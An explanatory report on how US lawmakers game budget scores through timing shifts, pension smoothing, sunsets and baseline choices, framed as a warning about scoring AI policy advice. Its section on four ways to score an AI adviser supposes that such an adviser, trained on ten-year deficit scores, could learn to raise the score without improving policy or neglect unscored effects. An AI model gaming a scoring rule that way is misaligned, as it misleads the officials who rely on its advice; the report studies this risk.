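# How Budget Scoring Rules Are Gamed, and What That Warns About Scored AI Policy Advice

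## What is a budget score, and what would it mean to score AI advice?

A budget score is an official estimate of how much a proposed law would add to, or take from, a government's budget over a set number of years. Legislatures use scores to compare proposals and to enforce limits on borrowing. In the United States the main scorer is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of about 270 people. Congress created it in 1974 as an alternative to the president's budget staff. Lawmakers know the scoring rules in advance and can write bills to suit them, and there is a detailed record of how they have done so over five decades. Officials can now also ask an artificial intelligence (AI) system for policy advice, and anyone who wants to know whether that advice is good will be tempted to score it.

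### Who scores a bill, and how

The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves. The agency publishes about a thousand of these estimates a year (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). For changes to income, payroll, excise, estate and gift taxes, CBO must use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of both chambers whose staff estimate revenue. Some bills need estimates from both, such as the 2022 reconciliation bill, for which JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants.

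Much of the contact between scorers and lawmakers happens earlier and in private. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) answers thousands of requests for informal help each year, and its analysts often give committee staff preliminary estimates for a range of options before any of them is public. CBO acknowledges that staff sometimes change a proposal in response to these estimates. Sponsors can therefore learn roughly how an idea will score, change it and ask again.

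The analysts start from the text of the bill as written, without guessing how Congress might amend it later. They then estimate how people, firms and states would respond. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025) describes a 2023 railway bill that would have created a fund to reimburse communities for cleaning up spills of hazardous material. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year in response costs. Other estimates are based on less evidence. For a bill that gave members of the armed forces more time to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, CBO had only limited information from federal agencies, and estimated that 75 per cent would take part.

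Analysts then compare the bill with a baseline, which is CBO's projection of spending and revenue if current laws generally stay in place. The score is the difference between that projection and what they expect if the bill passes. Both estimates are uncertain, and the choice of baseline is open to dispute, because extending expiring tax cuts looks expensive against a baseline in which they lapse and free against one in which they continue.

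A budget score is a single figure, usually covering ten years, from the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Most estimates also assume that a policy won't change the size of the economy, so they include a parent's decision to claim a benefit but not the benefit's effect on national output. When Congress asks, CBO does a dynamic analysis, which includes such effects.

The figure is hard to check afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office has said it is often difficult or impossible to judge how accurate its estimates for enacted laws were. Congress may have changed the bill after the estimate, or the cost may be part of a much larger account and impossible to separate out.

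Suppose a bill would pay $2,000 a year to each eligible family, 6.25 million families qualify, and analysts expect 80 per cent of them to claim the money. Paying those five million families would cost $10 billion a year. If current law contains no such payment, the baseline is zero and the ten-year score is $100 billion, ignoring inflation and population growth. If the bill instead replaced an older credit that already cost $3 billion a year, the score would be $70 billion. And if analysts expected 90 per cent of eligible families to claim the new credit, the original bill would score at $112.5 billion with the same text.

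### Why the number matters

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) cost estimates, or scores, are advisory, and the budget committees enforce the budget rules, according to *CBO Describes Its Cost-Estimating Process*. But in practice, Congress generally relies on estimates from CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) when it decides whether a bill complies with those rules, as Lynch and Gravelle (2023) note in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*.

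Congressional drafters treat a bill's score as close to decisive. Natasha Sarin's *Broken Budgeting* cites a survey of drafters by the law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck. One drafter said that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". Another described starting from a number and retrofitting the policy to it. Sarin, a Yale law professor and former Treasury official, wants the system changed, and her article argues openly for progressive policy. But the drafters were describing their own work, and their account fits CBO's description of staff revising proposals after a preliminary estimate. Their account doesn't show how often these revisions make a bill worse.

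Part of the pressure comes from pay-as-you-go (PAYGO) rules, which require Congress to offset tax cuts and new mandatory spending (spending that continues without an annual vote, such as Medicare) with spending cuts or revenue increases elsewhere. Under a 2010 statute, the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget staff, keeps two running scorecards that average the effects of new laws over five and ten years. The invented family credit would add $10 billion a year to each. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year at the end of a congressional session, the president must order largely across-the-board spending cuts big enough to remove it, though the law exempts many programmes.

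No president has ever had to give that order. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) reports that Congress excluded or removed $17.07 trillion from the ten-year scorecard between 2010 and 2025. In the latest case, described in the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026), laws from the 2025 session had put $444 billion a year on the ten-year scorecard and $529 billion a year on the five-year one. Congress then set both to zero with a provision in a spending law. This suggests that the automatic cuts give sponsors little reason to fear a bad score.

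Scores matter more in reconciliation, a procedure for carrying out the spending and revenue targets in Congress's annual budget resolution. Each committee that takes part receives a dollar target, and staff use the score to judge whether it complied. Most bills need three-fifths of the Senate to end debate, but a reconciliation bill gets at most 20 hours of debate, so a simple majority can pass it. Congress enacted 24 reconciliation bills between 1980 and February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026). They include the large tax laws of 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reconciliation 4.0* (2026) cites July 2026 press reports that House and White House leaders might seek two more before the current Congress ended.

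A bill that uses the easier vote is subject to the Byrd rule, which is named after Senator Robert Byrd and applies only in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six grounds on which a senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill. A senator can object if the provision has no effect on spending or revenue, has only an incidental effect on them, falls outside its committee's jurisdiction, changes Social Security's retirement and disability programmes, or adds to the deficit when its committee has missed its target. The sixth ground is that the provision adds to the deficit in any year after the budget window, the period that the bill covers, unless other provisions in the same committee's part of the bill offset the increase in that year. If the objection succeeds, the Senate strikes the provision and keeps the rest of the bill.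 Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

In 2003, for instance, Senator Sessions proposed an amendment to a tax bill whose budget window ran to 2013. The bill paid for temporary tax cuts with permanent revenue increases, and the amendment would have ended those increases in 2015. This would have increased the deficit beyond the window, and a Byrd rule objection blocked the amendment.

The same credit for families can fare quite differently depending on how its sponsors pay for it and when it ends:

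| Version of the $10 billion credit | Ten-year score | Added to the deficit in year 11 | Byrd rule's test for later deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, no offset | $100 billion | $10 billion | Fails |
| Permanent, with a permanent tax increase of $10 billion a year | $0 | $0 | Passes |
| Permanent, with a tax increase of $20 billion a year for five years | $0 | $10 billion | Fails |
| Ends after year 10, no offset | $100 billion | $0 | Passes |

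The two versions with a tax increase have the same ten-year score, although one of them adds $10 billion to the deficit every year from year 11 on. Outside reconciliation, where the Byrd rule does not apply, a reader who saw only those scores could not tell the two versions apart.

### Four ways to score an AI adviser

In this report, an AI adviser is a system, such as a large language model, that recommends policies to officials. Its advice is scored when someone uses a number representing some of the recommended policy's effects to train the system, choose it over a rival, or decide how much to trust it. There are at least four ways to produce that number.

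The closest equivalent to CBO for AI advice would be an independent body that estimates the effects of each recommendation before anyone adopts it. Parts of such a system already exist. CBO scores a bill as written, so it would score a bill that a committee drafted with an AI system's help like any other. CBO also publishes the code for some of its models, and outside groups such as the Penn Wharton Budget Model produce their own cost estimates. A developer could in principle run thousands of AI recommendations through tools like these and train on the results. A standing public office that scores AI advice as such is still only a proposal.

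Another method is to check the forecasts inside the advice. Suppose the adviser recommends a training grant and gives an 80 per cent chance that local employment will rise by two percentage points within three years. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The adviser would get 0.04 if employment rose by that much and 0.64 if it did not. Researchers already grade people and AI systems this way on questions with clear answers. Routinely requiring it for policy advice is still a proposal, and would be harder to do. Officials can observe the results only of policies they adopt, a ten-year effect takes ten years to appear, and employment might have risen without the grant. CBO has the same trouble when it reviews its own past estimates.

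Officials could also simply rate the advice. AI developers commonly collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Any government office could do the same with policy memos now. The rating would record how good the advice seemed to a reader at the time, usually well before the policy had any effect.

The cheapest method is to have another AI model grade each recommendation against written criteria. Developers already use models as graders in both training and testing, so extending the practice to policy advice takes little more than a new set of criteria. If those criteria included "reduces the ten-year deficit," the adviser would be trained on a measure with the same limits as a budget score.

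### Manipulation and neglect

A score can mislead in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is manipulation, which means raising the score without improving the policy. Suppose the government owes hospitals $10 billion on the last day of the budget window, and a bill moves the payment to the next day. The bill scores as saving $10 billion, even though taxpayers still pay the hospitals the same amount.

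Neglect means improving what the score counts at the expense of what it leaves out. A tax credit for parents costs money at once, and the score includes that cost. If the credit also helps children earn more as adults, the gain may arrive 25 years later. *There's a new entrant in the "bill scoring" game* (Hollenhorst 2024) quotes CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, as saying that most of the agency's cost estimates stop at ten years. A committee with a dollar target can cut the credit and reduce the deficit within those ten years. Neglect is the harder of the two to see because that saving is real. An auditor who followed the hospital payment past the deadline would find that nothing had been saved, but even an accurate ten-year estimate of the tax credit would omit the children's later earnings. Separate rules also exclude certain savings that occur within the ten years.

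Neglect can also happen without bad faith. An AI adviser trained on ten-year deficit estimates could learn to recommend against such credits simply because the recommendations that scored well tended to leave them out. The same training could reward a proposal to pay the hospitals a day late.

It is unclear whether either would happen, because the evidence from budgeting comes from legislators, who worry about voters and careers and control the rules. When the PAYGO scorecards would have triggered automatic cuts, Congress voted to erase the balances. An AI adviser can't vote to change the rules, and it may have no reasons like a senator's for wanting a good score. But it would work under the same conditions that shaped the legislators' record, a known rule and repeated chances to satisfy it, and it could try far more versions of a proposal than committee staff who must wait for CBO to respond.

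## How does moving money across the end of the ten-year window create savings on paper?

A budget score leaves out whatever the Treasury pays or collects after the budget window closes. The federal fiscal year ends on September 30, so a company's payment to the Treasury on September 15 of the tenth year improves the score, while the same payment on October 15 has no effect. A timing shift exploits this by moving a payment or receipt across the end of the window without changing its total. Congress has passed timing shifts nearly as simple as the invented example of paying hospitals a day late.

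### Changing a date

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 raised the limits on annual spending for two years, and its sponsors needed savings to offset the cost. The budget window covered fiscal years 2016 through 2025. Employers with traditional pension plans pay yearly premiums to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal insurer that takes over plans when companies cannot pay the benefits they promised. Premiums for 2025 were due in October 2025, just after the window closed, and the act moved the due date to September 15. *Five Gimmicks Only Budget Wonks Get* (2015), published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a private group that campaigns for smaller deficits, puts the resulting savings at about $2.6 billion in fiscal 2025, with an equal cost in 2026.

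The Treasury did gain the use of $2.6 billion for about a month. At 3 per cent interest, that is worth $6.5 million, or one four-hundredth of the amount scored.

The same act extended automatic cuts in Medicare payments by another year. Those cuts would normally have run from February 2025 through January 2026, with the last four months falling in fiscal 2026, after the ten-year window ended. Congress instead put the full year's cuts into the first six months. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Playing By the (Budget) Rules*, this added about $5 billion to the savings in year ten, and the government would lose the same amount by February 2026.

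| Change | Year ten (fiscal 2025), counted | Year eleven (fiscal 2026), not counted | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension-insurance premiums due in September instead of October | $2.6 billion saved | $2.6 billion lost | $0 |
| A year of Medicare cuts packed into six months | About $5 billion saved | About $5 billion lost | About $0 |

Neither change is easy to spot in a summary of the act. The National Taxpayers Union's *The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 by the Numbers* lists the premium changes as one reform worth $6.5 billion over ten years. That total includes a real increase in premiums, but about two-fifths of the savings came from the new due date.

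The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimate of Budgetary Effects of the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (2015) shows about $76 billion of savings over the decade, including about $35 billion in 2025 alone. The two shifts account for only about $7.6 billion of the 2025 savings. Much of the rest came from measures that would save real money, though not until ten years later, such as the extra year of automatic cuts. PAYGO law already barred some shifts between years ten and eleven from counting, but not those that bring spending cuts forward.

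### Collecting first and paying later

A new programme can have the same effect if it collects money for several years before it pays any out. The CLASS Act, part of the 2010 health insurance law known as the Affordable Care Act, was a federal plan to help people with the cost of long-term care in return for premiums, which would start before the benefits. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget says the plan was scored as saving $70 billion over ten years, although benefits would eventually have exceeded premiums.

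A private insurer that collected those premiums would have to hold reserves against future claims. The federal budget mostly records cash when it changes hands, so the premiums counted as savings, while most of the claims would come after the window and did not count. If a subscriber paid $1,000 a year from the first year and began drawing $20,000 a year in the fifteenth, the ten-year score would record a $10,000 gain and leave out the benefits, which would cost twice that amount each year.

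The programme never opened, because the health law that created it also required the health secretary to set premiums that would keep it solvent for 75 years. In October 2011 the Obama administration announced that it had found no workable way to do so. Congress repealed the plan in January 2013, but the $70 billion had already improved the health law's score.

Congress can also collect tax early through retirement accounts. Savers in a traditional account pay tax when they withdraw the money, while savers in a Roth account pay tax before they put it in and withdraw it tax-free. If Congress makes it easier to convert traditional accounts into Roth accounts, the government collects tax now that it would otherwise have collected when people retired. Roll Call's *For Budgeting, Tough Accounting for ‘Gimmicks’* reports that lawmakers used such a provision, proposed by Senate Republicans, to help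 pay for a budget deal called the fiscal cliff agreement.

### How pension smoothing works

Congress has used a more elaborate timing shift, pension smoothing, in at least six laws since 2010. It lets companies pay less into their pension funds now and more later, which raises their taxable profits at first and lowers them afterwards. Pension smoothing may appeal to lawmakers partly because the link between the pension rule and tax receipts is technical.

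A company with a traditional pension plan has promised its workers fixed payments for decades to come. Federal law requires it to compare the assets in its pension fund with the present value of those promises, meaning the amount that would cover them if invested today. If the assets fall short, the company generally has to make up the difference in seven equal annual instalments.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the interest rate in the calculation. At a higher rate, money set aside today grows faster, so the company needs less of it. In *The Highway Bill “Pension Gimmick”*, the Tax Foundation economist Alan Cole gives the example of a $1 payment due in a year, which is worth 96 cents today at 4 per cent and 94 cents at 6 per cent. The difference compounds over time, so a $1 million payment due in 20 years is worth about $456,000 today at 4 per cent and about $312,000 at 6 per cent.

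The law takes its rates from high-quality corporate bonds, averaged over two years. It uses one rate for benefits due within five years, another for the following fifteen and a third for everything after that. Interest rates fell after the 2008 financial crisis, so the same promises looked more expensive, and employers owed larger contributions when many were short of cash. In 2012 Congress responded with a "corridor" that keeps each rate within a band around its own 25-year average. For 2012 the band ran from 90 to 110 per cent of that average. Market rates were far below their long-run average, so the lower limit raised the law's rates.

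An invented company owes its retirees a single payment of $460 million in 20 years and has $161 million in its pension fund. At a market rate of 4 per cent, the promise is worth about $210 million today, so the company is $49 million short and must pay $7 million a year for seven years. If the 25-year average rate is 6 per cent, the corridor lifts the company's rate to 90 per cent of that, or 5.4 per cent, and the promise is worth about $161 million. The shortfall disappears, although the company still owes its retirees $460 million.

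Suppose the corridor lapses after five years. The $49 million gap then returns, and the company pays its seven instalments in years six to twelve. Pension contributions are tax-deductible, so each year without an instalment adds $7 million to taxable profit. With a tax rate of 20 per cent, and ignoring interest and investment returns, the Treasury's receipts change as follows:

| Years | Instalment without smoothing, per year | Instalment with smoothing, per year | Change in tax, per year | Change in tax over the period |
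|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $7 million | $0 | +$1.4 million | +$7.0 million |
| 6 and 7 | $7 million | $7 million | $0 | $0 |
| 8 to 10 | $0 | $7 million | −$1.4 million | −$4.2 million |
| **Ten-year score** | | | | **+$2.8 million** |
| 11 and 12 | $0 | $7 million | −$1.4 million | −$2.8 million |
| **All twelve years** | | | | **$0** |

The company pays $49 million either way, and the Treasury collects the same tax over twelve years. The score is positive only because two of the five years in which the Treasury loses revenue fall after the window. A real company would end up paying somewhat more, and deducting more in later years, because the pension fund would miss out on returns from the delayed contributions.

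The official estimates also depend on what companies do with the money they keep. Cole explains that JCT assumes this money stays in the business as taxable profit.

### From doctors' pay to highways

Congress used an early version in June 2010, when a 21 per cent cut in Medicare's payments to doctors took effect. It moved to reverse the cut for six months, at a cost of a little over $6 billion. Other changes to Medicare covered about $4 billion of that, and letting companies postpone pension contributions covered the remaining $2 billion. Donald Marron's *Gaming the Budget Window* describes how the postponement raised tax receipts by about $6 billion through 2016, then lowered them by about $4 billion from 2017 to 2020 and by about $2 billion more after the window closed. The law gave employers longer to make their catch-up payments instead of changing interest rates, but it affected the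 score similarly.

Congress enacted the corridor two years later in a highway law known as MAP-21. The Congressional Budget Office (2012) estimated that the law's pension provisions would raise $17.6 billion in tax through 2018 and lose $8.8 billion over the next four years. The estimated net gain was $8.7 billion by the end of the window in 2022, when receipts would still be running $2.6 billion a year lower than without the provisions.

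Congress had designed the corridor to weaken over time. Its lower limit was to fall from 90 per cent of the 25-year average in 2012 to 85, 80 and 75 per cent in the next three years, and then to 70 per cent from 2016. Lawmakers soon began trying to extend the corridor whenever they needed an offset. They proposed using an extension to pay for repealing a tax on medical devices in October 2013, and for extending unemployment benefits in early 2014. Neither proposal became law.

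The estimates for the 2014 proposals are easy to confuse because they are close and each proposal would have extended the same provision. The first unemployment bill, S. 1845, would have raised $17 billion over six years and lost $13 billion over the next five, according to Roll Call. It failed in the Senate on February 6, when a motion to limit debate fell short of 60 votes. A separate Senate deal would have extended benefits by five months. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *There They Go Again* estimates that this deal would have raised $18.9 billion from 2014 to 2019 and lost $12.9 billion from 2020 to 2024. The highway law that Congress enacted that summer was estimated to raise $18.7 billion and lose $12.3 billion over the same two periods.

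House leaders never brought the five-month deal to a vote, but not necessarily because they objected to how it was paid for. Ed Lorenzen of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget told Roll Call early in 2014 that House leaders had seriously considered pension smoothing, and by July they were using it themselves. Lorenzen had also complained that lawmakers rely on such provisions when it suits them and criticise them when it does not.

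In July, the Highway Trust Fund, which pays for federal road and transit programmes mainly out of fuel taxes, was about to run short. The federal petrol tax had stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 and had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power (NPR, 2014). The House Committee on Ways and Means, which writes tax bills, wanted to top up the fund without a permanent tax increase and in a way that was "budget-neutral".

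Its bill moved $9.765 billion from the general budget into the fund. The House's budget resolution counted such a transfer as new spending and required it to be fully offset, according to a legislative bulletin, *The Senate Amendment to HR 5021 Highway and Transportation Funding Act* (2014). Pension smoothing supplied $6.387 billion. A one-year extension of customs fees supplied another $3.542 billion, all of it in 2024, the last year of the window. Together they came to $9.929 billion, just enough to cover the transfer, which would keep highway programmes going until the end of May 2015.

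The official tables for the two highway laws show the gains and losses year by year. The 2014 figures come from the House Committee on Ways and Means' *Highway and Transportation Funding Act of 2014* (2014), which reproduces estimates from JCT and CBO. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and positive numbers are reductions in the deficit.

| Fiscal year | 2012 law: tax receipts | 2014 law: tax receipts | 2014 law: pension insurance | 2014 law: total |
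|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 595 | | | |
| 2013 | 2,391 | | | |
| 2014 | 4,501 | 749 | 0 | 749 |
| 2015 | 5,044 | 2,717 | 15 | 2,732 |
| 2016 | 3,540 | 4,136 | 70 | 4,206 |
| 2017 | 1,446 | 4,551 | 150 | 4,701 |
| 2018 | 74 | 3,872 | 210 | 4,082 |
| 2019 | −882 | 2,015 | 235 | 2,250 |
| 2020 | −2,303 | 23 | 215 | 238 |
| 2021 | −3,046 | −1,758 | 195 | −1,563 |
| 2022 | −2,616 | −3,321 | 130 | −3,191 |
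| 2023 | | −4,052 | 40 | −4,012 |
| 2024 | | −3,779 | −25 | −3,804 |
| **Total in window** | **8,744** | **5,152** | **1,235** | **6,387** |

By 2024 the 2014 provision was losing $3.8 billion a year. Two more years like that would have wiped out the $6.4 billion gain. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget expected the provision to lose at least another $7 billion after the window, which would make it a small net cost.

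The pension-insurance column contains an odder saving, of $1.2 billion. Employers pay higher premiums to PBGC when their plans are underfunded. Smoothing would leave plans more underfunded, so CBO expected PBGC to collect more. CBO also expected some plans to fail sooner and others to fail with fewer assets for PBGC to take over, which would raise PBGC's costs. The $1.2 billion is the extra premiums minus those costs within the window, so on balance the score improved because pensions became riskier. By 2024, the added costs already exceeded the extra premiums.

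The Congressional Budget Office (2014) stated in the summary of its estimate that the bill would increase underfunding in pension plans. Its table also showed the losses at the end, but the House rule applied to the total.

In committee, an amendment to shorten the highway extension and replace the pension provision with other revenue failed 23 to 16. The House then passed the bill 367 to 55. The Senate preferred a version with only $2.7 billion of pension smoothing but accepted the House version on July 31. According to LegiScan's *Highway and Transportation Funding Act of 2014* (2014), the bill kept its effects off the PAYGO scorecards. The offsets therefore helped sponsors satisfy the House's rule and describe the bill as paid for, but they did not affect the automatic cuts that PAYGO can trigger.

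The 2014 law also scored well partly because of the 2012 law. The baseline in 2014 included the catch-up payments that companies had put off two years earlier and would soon have to make, so putting them off again counted as new revenue. Each extension can score well this way, by postponing the losses that an earlier law created.

Congress extended the corridor again in the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, which also moved the premium date. Budget Counsel's *Counsel Report on the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015* (2018) lists both provisions under the same title of the act. Congress used smoothing again in the American Rescue Plan, a pandemic relief law, in March 2021. That August, senators were considering an infrastructure bill that would raise about $2.8 billion by extending the new provisions another five years, according to the American Action Forum's *Pension Smoothing, Ephemeral Revenue,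 and Budget Gimmicks* (2021). The bill became law in November.

### Does smoothing protect companies from volatile interest rates?

The corridor can reasonably be defended as pension policy. Pension promises last for decades, so it may make little sense for a company's contribution to jump because bond yields fell in one year. A sudden demand for cash in a recession can also hurt the employer on which the pension depends. Even the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that calls smoothing a budget gimmick, accepts that some cushion against volatile rates is sensible. The Ways and Means Committee made a version of this argument in 2014, when rates were still low compared with the previous 25 years. It thought employers should be able to spread the resulting higher contributions over a longer period.

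This fits the 2012 law better than the later ones. The original corridor came with a timetable for phasing it out, and it had an upper limit as well as a lower one, so it would have increased contributions when rates were high. The lower limit was due to fall to 70 per cent by 2016, but the 2014 law kept it at 90 per cent through 2017, and the 2015 law extended that through 2020. The American Academy of Actuaries (2014) objected in July 2014 that Congress had meant the relief to be short-term. It warned that an extension would defer pension costs to future generations, distort the measurement of what plans owed and make workers' benefits less secure.

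A 25-year average also works poorly when rates are falling steadily, though it is a reasonable guide when they move up and down around a stable level. In 2014 the average still included the late 1980s and the 1990s, when rates were much higher, so the corridor held the rate above anything a pension fund could then earn on safe bonds. The older rules already provided some smoothing, because they averaged bond yields over two years and gave companies seven years to fill a gap.

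Congress did not use the smoothed rates for every purpose. The 2012 law required many plans to send workers a notice showing how well funded the plan was with and without the adjustment. A plan whose sponsor is in bankruptcy can pay out lump sums only if it is fully funded, and the 2014 law required plans to use the unadjusted rates for that test. Lawmakers seem to have wanted the less favorable estimate of a plan's funding when money was about to leave it permanently.

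Later events give the defence of smoothing some support. The American Action Forum reported in 2021 that single-employer plans as a group had enough money to cover their promises, though some individual plans did not. Interest rates then rose sharply from 2022, which reduced the present value of pension promises without any extra contributions. A company that had followed the unsmoothed rules in 2012 might have paid in more than it turned out to need. It is therefore hard to say how much smoothing harmed pensions, and the tax losses in the 2020s may have been smaller than JCT forecast.

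But even if companies needed the relief, that does not make it a way to pay for roads. If Congress believed that companies needed steadier contributions, it could have passed the corridor on its own, without using the temporary revenue to offset other spending, and it could have made the corridor permanent. Instead it extended the relief for a few years at a time, in bills about highways, spending limits, pandemic aid and infrastructure, where the revenue was useful. This pattern fits Lorenzen's description of most budget gimmicks as provisions that nobody would propose if they did not help to meet a budget rule.

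Some accusations of gimmickry are political. Scott Lilly of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told Roll Call that what counts as a gimmick often depends on who is judging, and argued that the spending cuts then in force also deferred costs the government would eventually have to meet. Pension smoothing caused unusually little disagreement. By early 2014, analysts at the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities had both condemned it, but Congress later used it in four more laws.

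## How do expiry dates and the choice of baseline hide the cost of a lasting policy?

The timing shifts that Congress has used to pay for roads and budget deals are mostly worth a few billion dollars each. Expiry dates, or sunsets, have kept trillions of dollars out of official scores. Sponsors who want a lasting tax cut can write it to end after a few years, and the score will cover only those years. By the time the tax cut is due to expire, people rely on it and Congress is under pressure to extend it. If the scorer then uses a current-policy baseline, which assumes that expiring policies continue, the extension appears to cost nothing.

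The invented credit for families costs $10 billion a year, so a permanent version scores at $100 billion over ten years. A version that ends after year five scores at $50 billion. Suppose Congress makes the temporary version permanent in year five, in a bill whose budget window runs from year six to year fifteen. The extension scores at $100 billion against a current-law baseline, and the two scores add up to the $150 billion that families receive over the fifteen years. If Congress uses a current-policy baseline instead, the extension scores at zero and no score includes the last $100 billion.

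Sponsors can also lower a policy's score by phasing it in. If the credit started at $1 billion and grew by $1 billion a year, it would reach its full $10 billion in year ten and score at $55 billion, though the next decade would cost $100 billion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) accepts that there are often good reasons to phase a policy in, but lowering its score isn't one of them.

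An expiry date can also lower the score of a spending programme. In 2014 the Senate passed a bill to let veterans use private health care at government expense, but only for three years. CRFB reports that CBO estimated the programme would cost $50 billion a year once fully phased in, more than doubling government spending on veterans' health care. A permanent version could have cost over $500 billion in a decade.

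### The tax cuts of 2001 and 2017

Sunsets spread through tax law after Republicans began using reconciliation for tax cuts without matching savings. Kysar (2018), in *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process*, describes an early attempt in 1999. To satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars a reconciliation bill from adding to deficits after the budget window, the drafters set the tax cuts to expire in 2009 but added a clause to restore them afterwards. A Byrd rule objection removed that clause, and President Clinton vetoed the bill.

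Congress used both sunsets and phase-ins in the 2001 tax law, the first of President George W. Bush's large tax cuts. Most of its provisions were set to end in December 2010, before the window closed in September 2011. The cuts to income tax rates phased in over five years, and other cuts took up to nine. The law scored at just under $1.35 trillion over the decade, but it was due to cost nearly $190 billion a year by 2010.

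The estate tax is the clearest example. The law reduced the tax in steps from 2002 and abolished it in 2010. These changes were scored as costing $138 billion over ten years, and CRFB notes that $54 billion of that fell in fiscal 2011, the last year of the window. Estates usually pay some months after a death, so most of the revenue lost by abolishing the tax in 2010 would fall in fiscal 2011. At $54 billion a year, three years without an estate tax would have cost more than the score for the whole decade.

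The law also repealed two limits on deductions and exemptions for people with high incomes. The repeal cost nothing for the first five years, then $1.3 billion in 2006 and $9.4 billion in 2010, according to *Four Timing Gimmicks That Could Disguise Fiscally Irresponsible Individual Tax Reform*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP). Bill Thomas, then chair of the House tax-writing committee, said such devices let Congress put "a pound and a half of sugar into a one-pound bag".

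The sponsors did not expect the tax cuts to end. CBPP quotes Dan Bartlett, Bush's communications director, as saying that a tax cut becomes "almost impossible to remove" once it is law, and that being able to "lay the trap" felt good. Congress extended all the Bush tax cuts in 2010 and made 82 per cent of them permanent in early 2013, without offsetting the cost either time. It did not make the other 18 per cent permanent, which suggests that the deadline forced some reconsideration.

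Congress repeated the method in the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which permanently cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent but set most of the tax cuts for individuals to expire after 2025. The expiries helped keep the ten-year score under $1.5 trillion and meet the Byrd rule, while lawmakers insisted that they did not intend to let the cuts lapse. In April 2018, as Kysar notes, CBO raised its estimate to $1.9 trillion, still assuming that the cuts would end on schedule.

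The 2017 law also scheduled tax increases on businesses to begin years later. From 2022, companies had to spread their deductions for research costs over five years instead of taking them at once, and after 2022 a generous write-off for new equipment began to shrink. Both changes raised revenue within the window, which improved the score. They took effect, but Congress reversed them in 2025. Restoring these and related business tax breaks cost $772 billion over ten years.

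### One bill and two baselines

By early 2025 the individual tax cuts in the 2017 law had less than a year to run. Making the law's temporary parts permanent would cost almost $4 trillion over ten years, or more than $4.5 trillion with interest. *One Big Beautiful Bill?* (Gale, Page and colleagues, 2026) describes how Republicans, who controlled both chambers and the White House, put the extensions into a single reconciliation bill. The House measured the bill against current law. The Senate allowed up to $1.5 trillion of deficit-financed tax cuts but did not count the extensions towards that limit.

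The Senate kept the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 tax law out of its bill's score by changing the baseline. The budget resolution let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjust the baseline for "current tax policy". The adjusted baseline included JCT's estimate of the cost of the extensions, as though Congress had already agreed to them. CBO (2025) scored the Senate bill as saving $508 billion against this baseline, although the same bill added about $3.3 trillion to deficits against current law.

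The table shows the main estimates for 2025 to 2034, in billions of dollars. Positive numbers are increases in the deficit.

| Version | Baseline | Before interest | With interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, June 27 text | Current law | 3,253 | 3,943 |
| Senate bill, June 27 text | Senate's current policy | −508 | |
| Enacted law | Current law | 3,394 | 4,113 |
| Enacted law, with ten temporary tax provisions made permanent (CBO) | Current law | 4,182 | 4,971 |
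| Enacted law, with temporary tax and spending provisions made permanent (CRFB) | Current law | 4,687 | 5,523 |

The current-law figures for the Senate version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA) come from CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*. The Senate bill's two scores differ by about $3.76 trillion, which is the assumed cost of extending the 26 provisions. Senators then made changes that added about $140 billion before passing the bill.

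Interest accounts for the difference between the $3.4 trillion and $4.1 trillion figures for the enacted law. CBO normally leaves interest on the extra debt out of a cost estimate, though its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that CBO has estimated it separately at Congress's request. Leaving interest out favours bills that cost money early and save it late. In an example from CRFB, a policy that added $100 billion to the deficit in 2018 and saved $100 billion in 2027 would score as neutral but add $28 billion in interest.

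The two "made permanent" totals differ because they cover different provisions. CBO's $5.0 trillion is the total if Congress keeps ten temporary tax provisions, which are listed in American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. CRFB's $5.5 trillion, from *What's In the One Big Beautiful Bill Act?* (2025), is the total if temporary increases in spending on defence, border security and other programmes also continue. The extra spending comes to about $505 billion, and interest on it accounts for most of the remaining $47 billion of the difference.

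The choice of baseline changed the estimated cost much more than the choice of forecaster did. Gale and colleagues compare several groups' current-law estimates of the enacted law, which range from $3.7 trillion to $5.1 trillion with interest. That spread is about $1.4 trillion, while the choice of baseline moved the Senate score by nearly $3.8 trillion.

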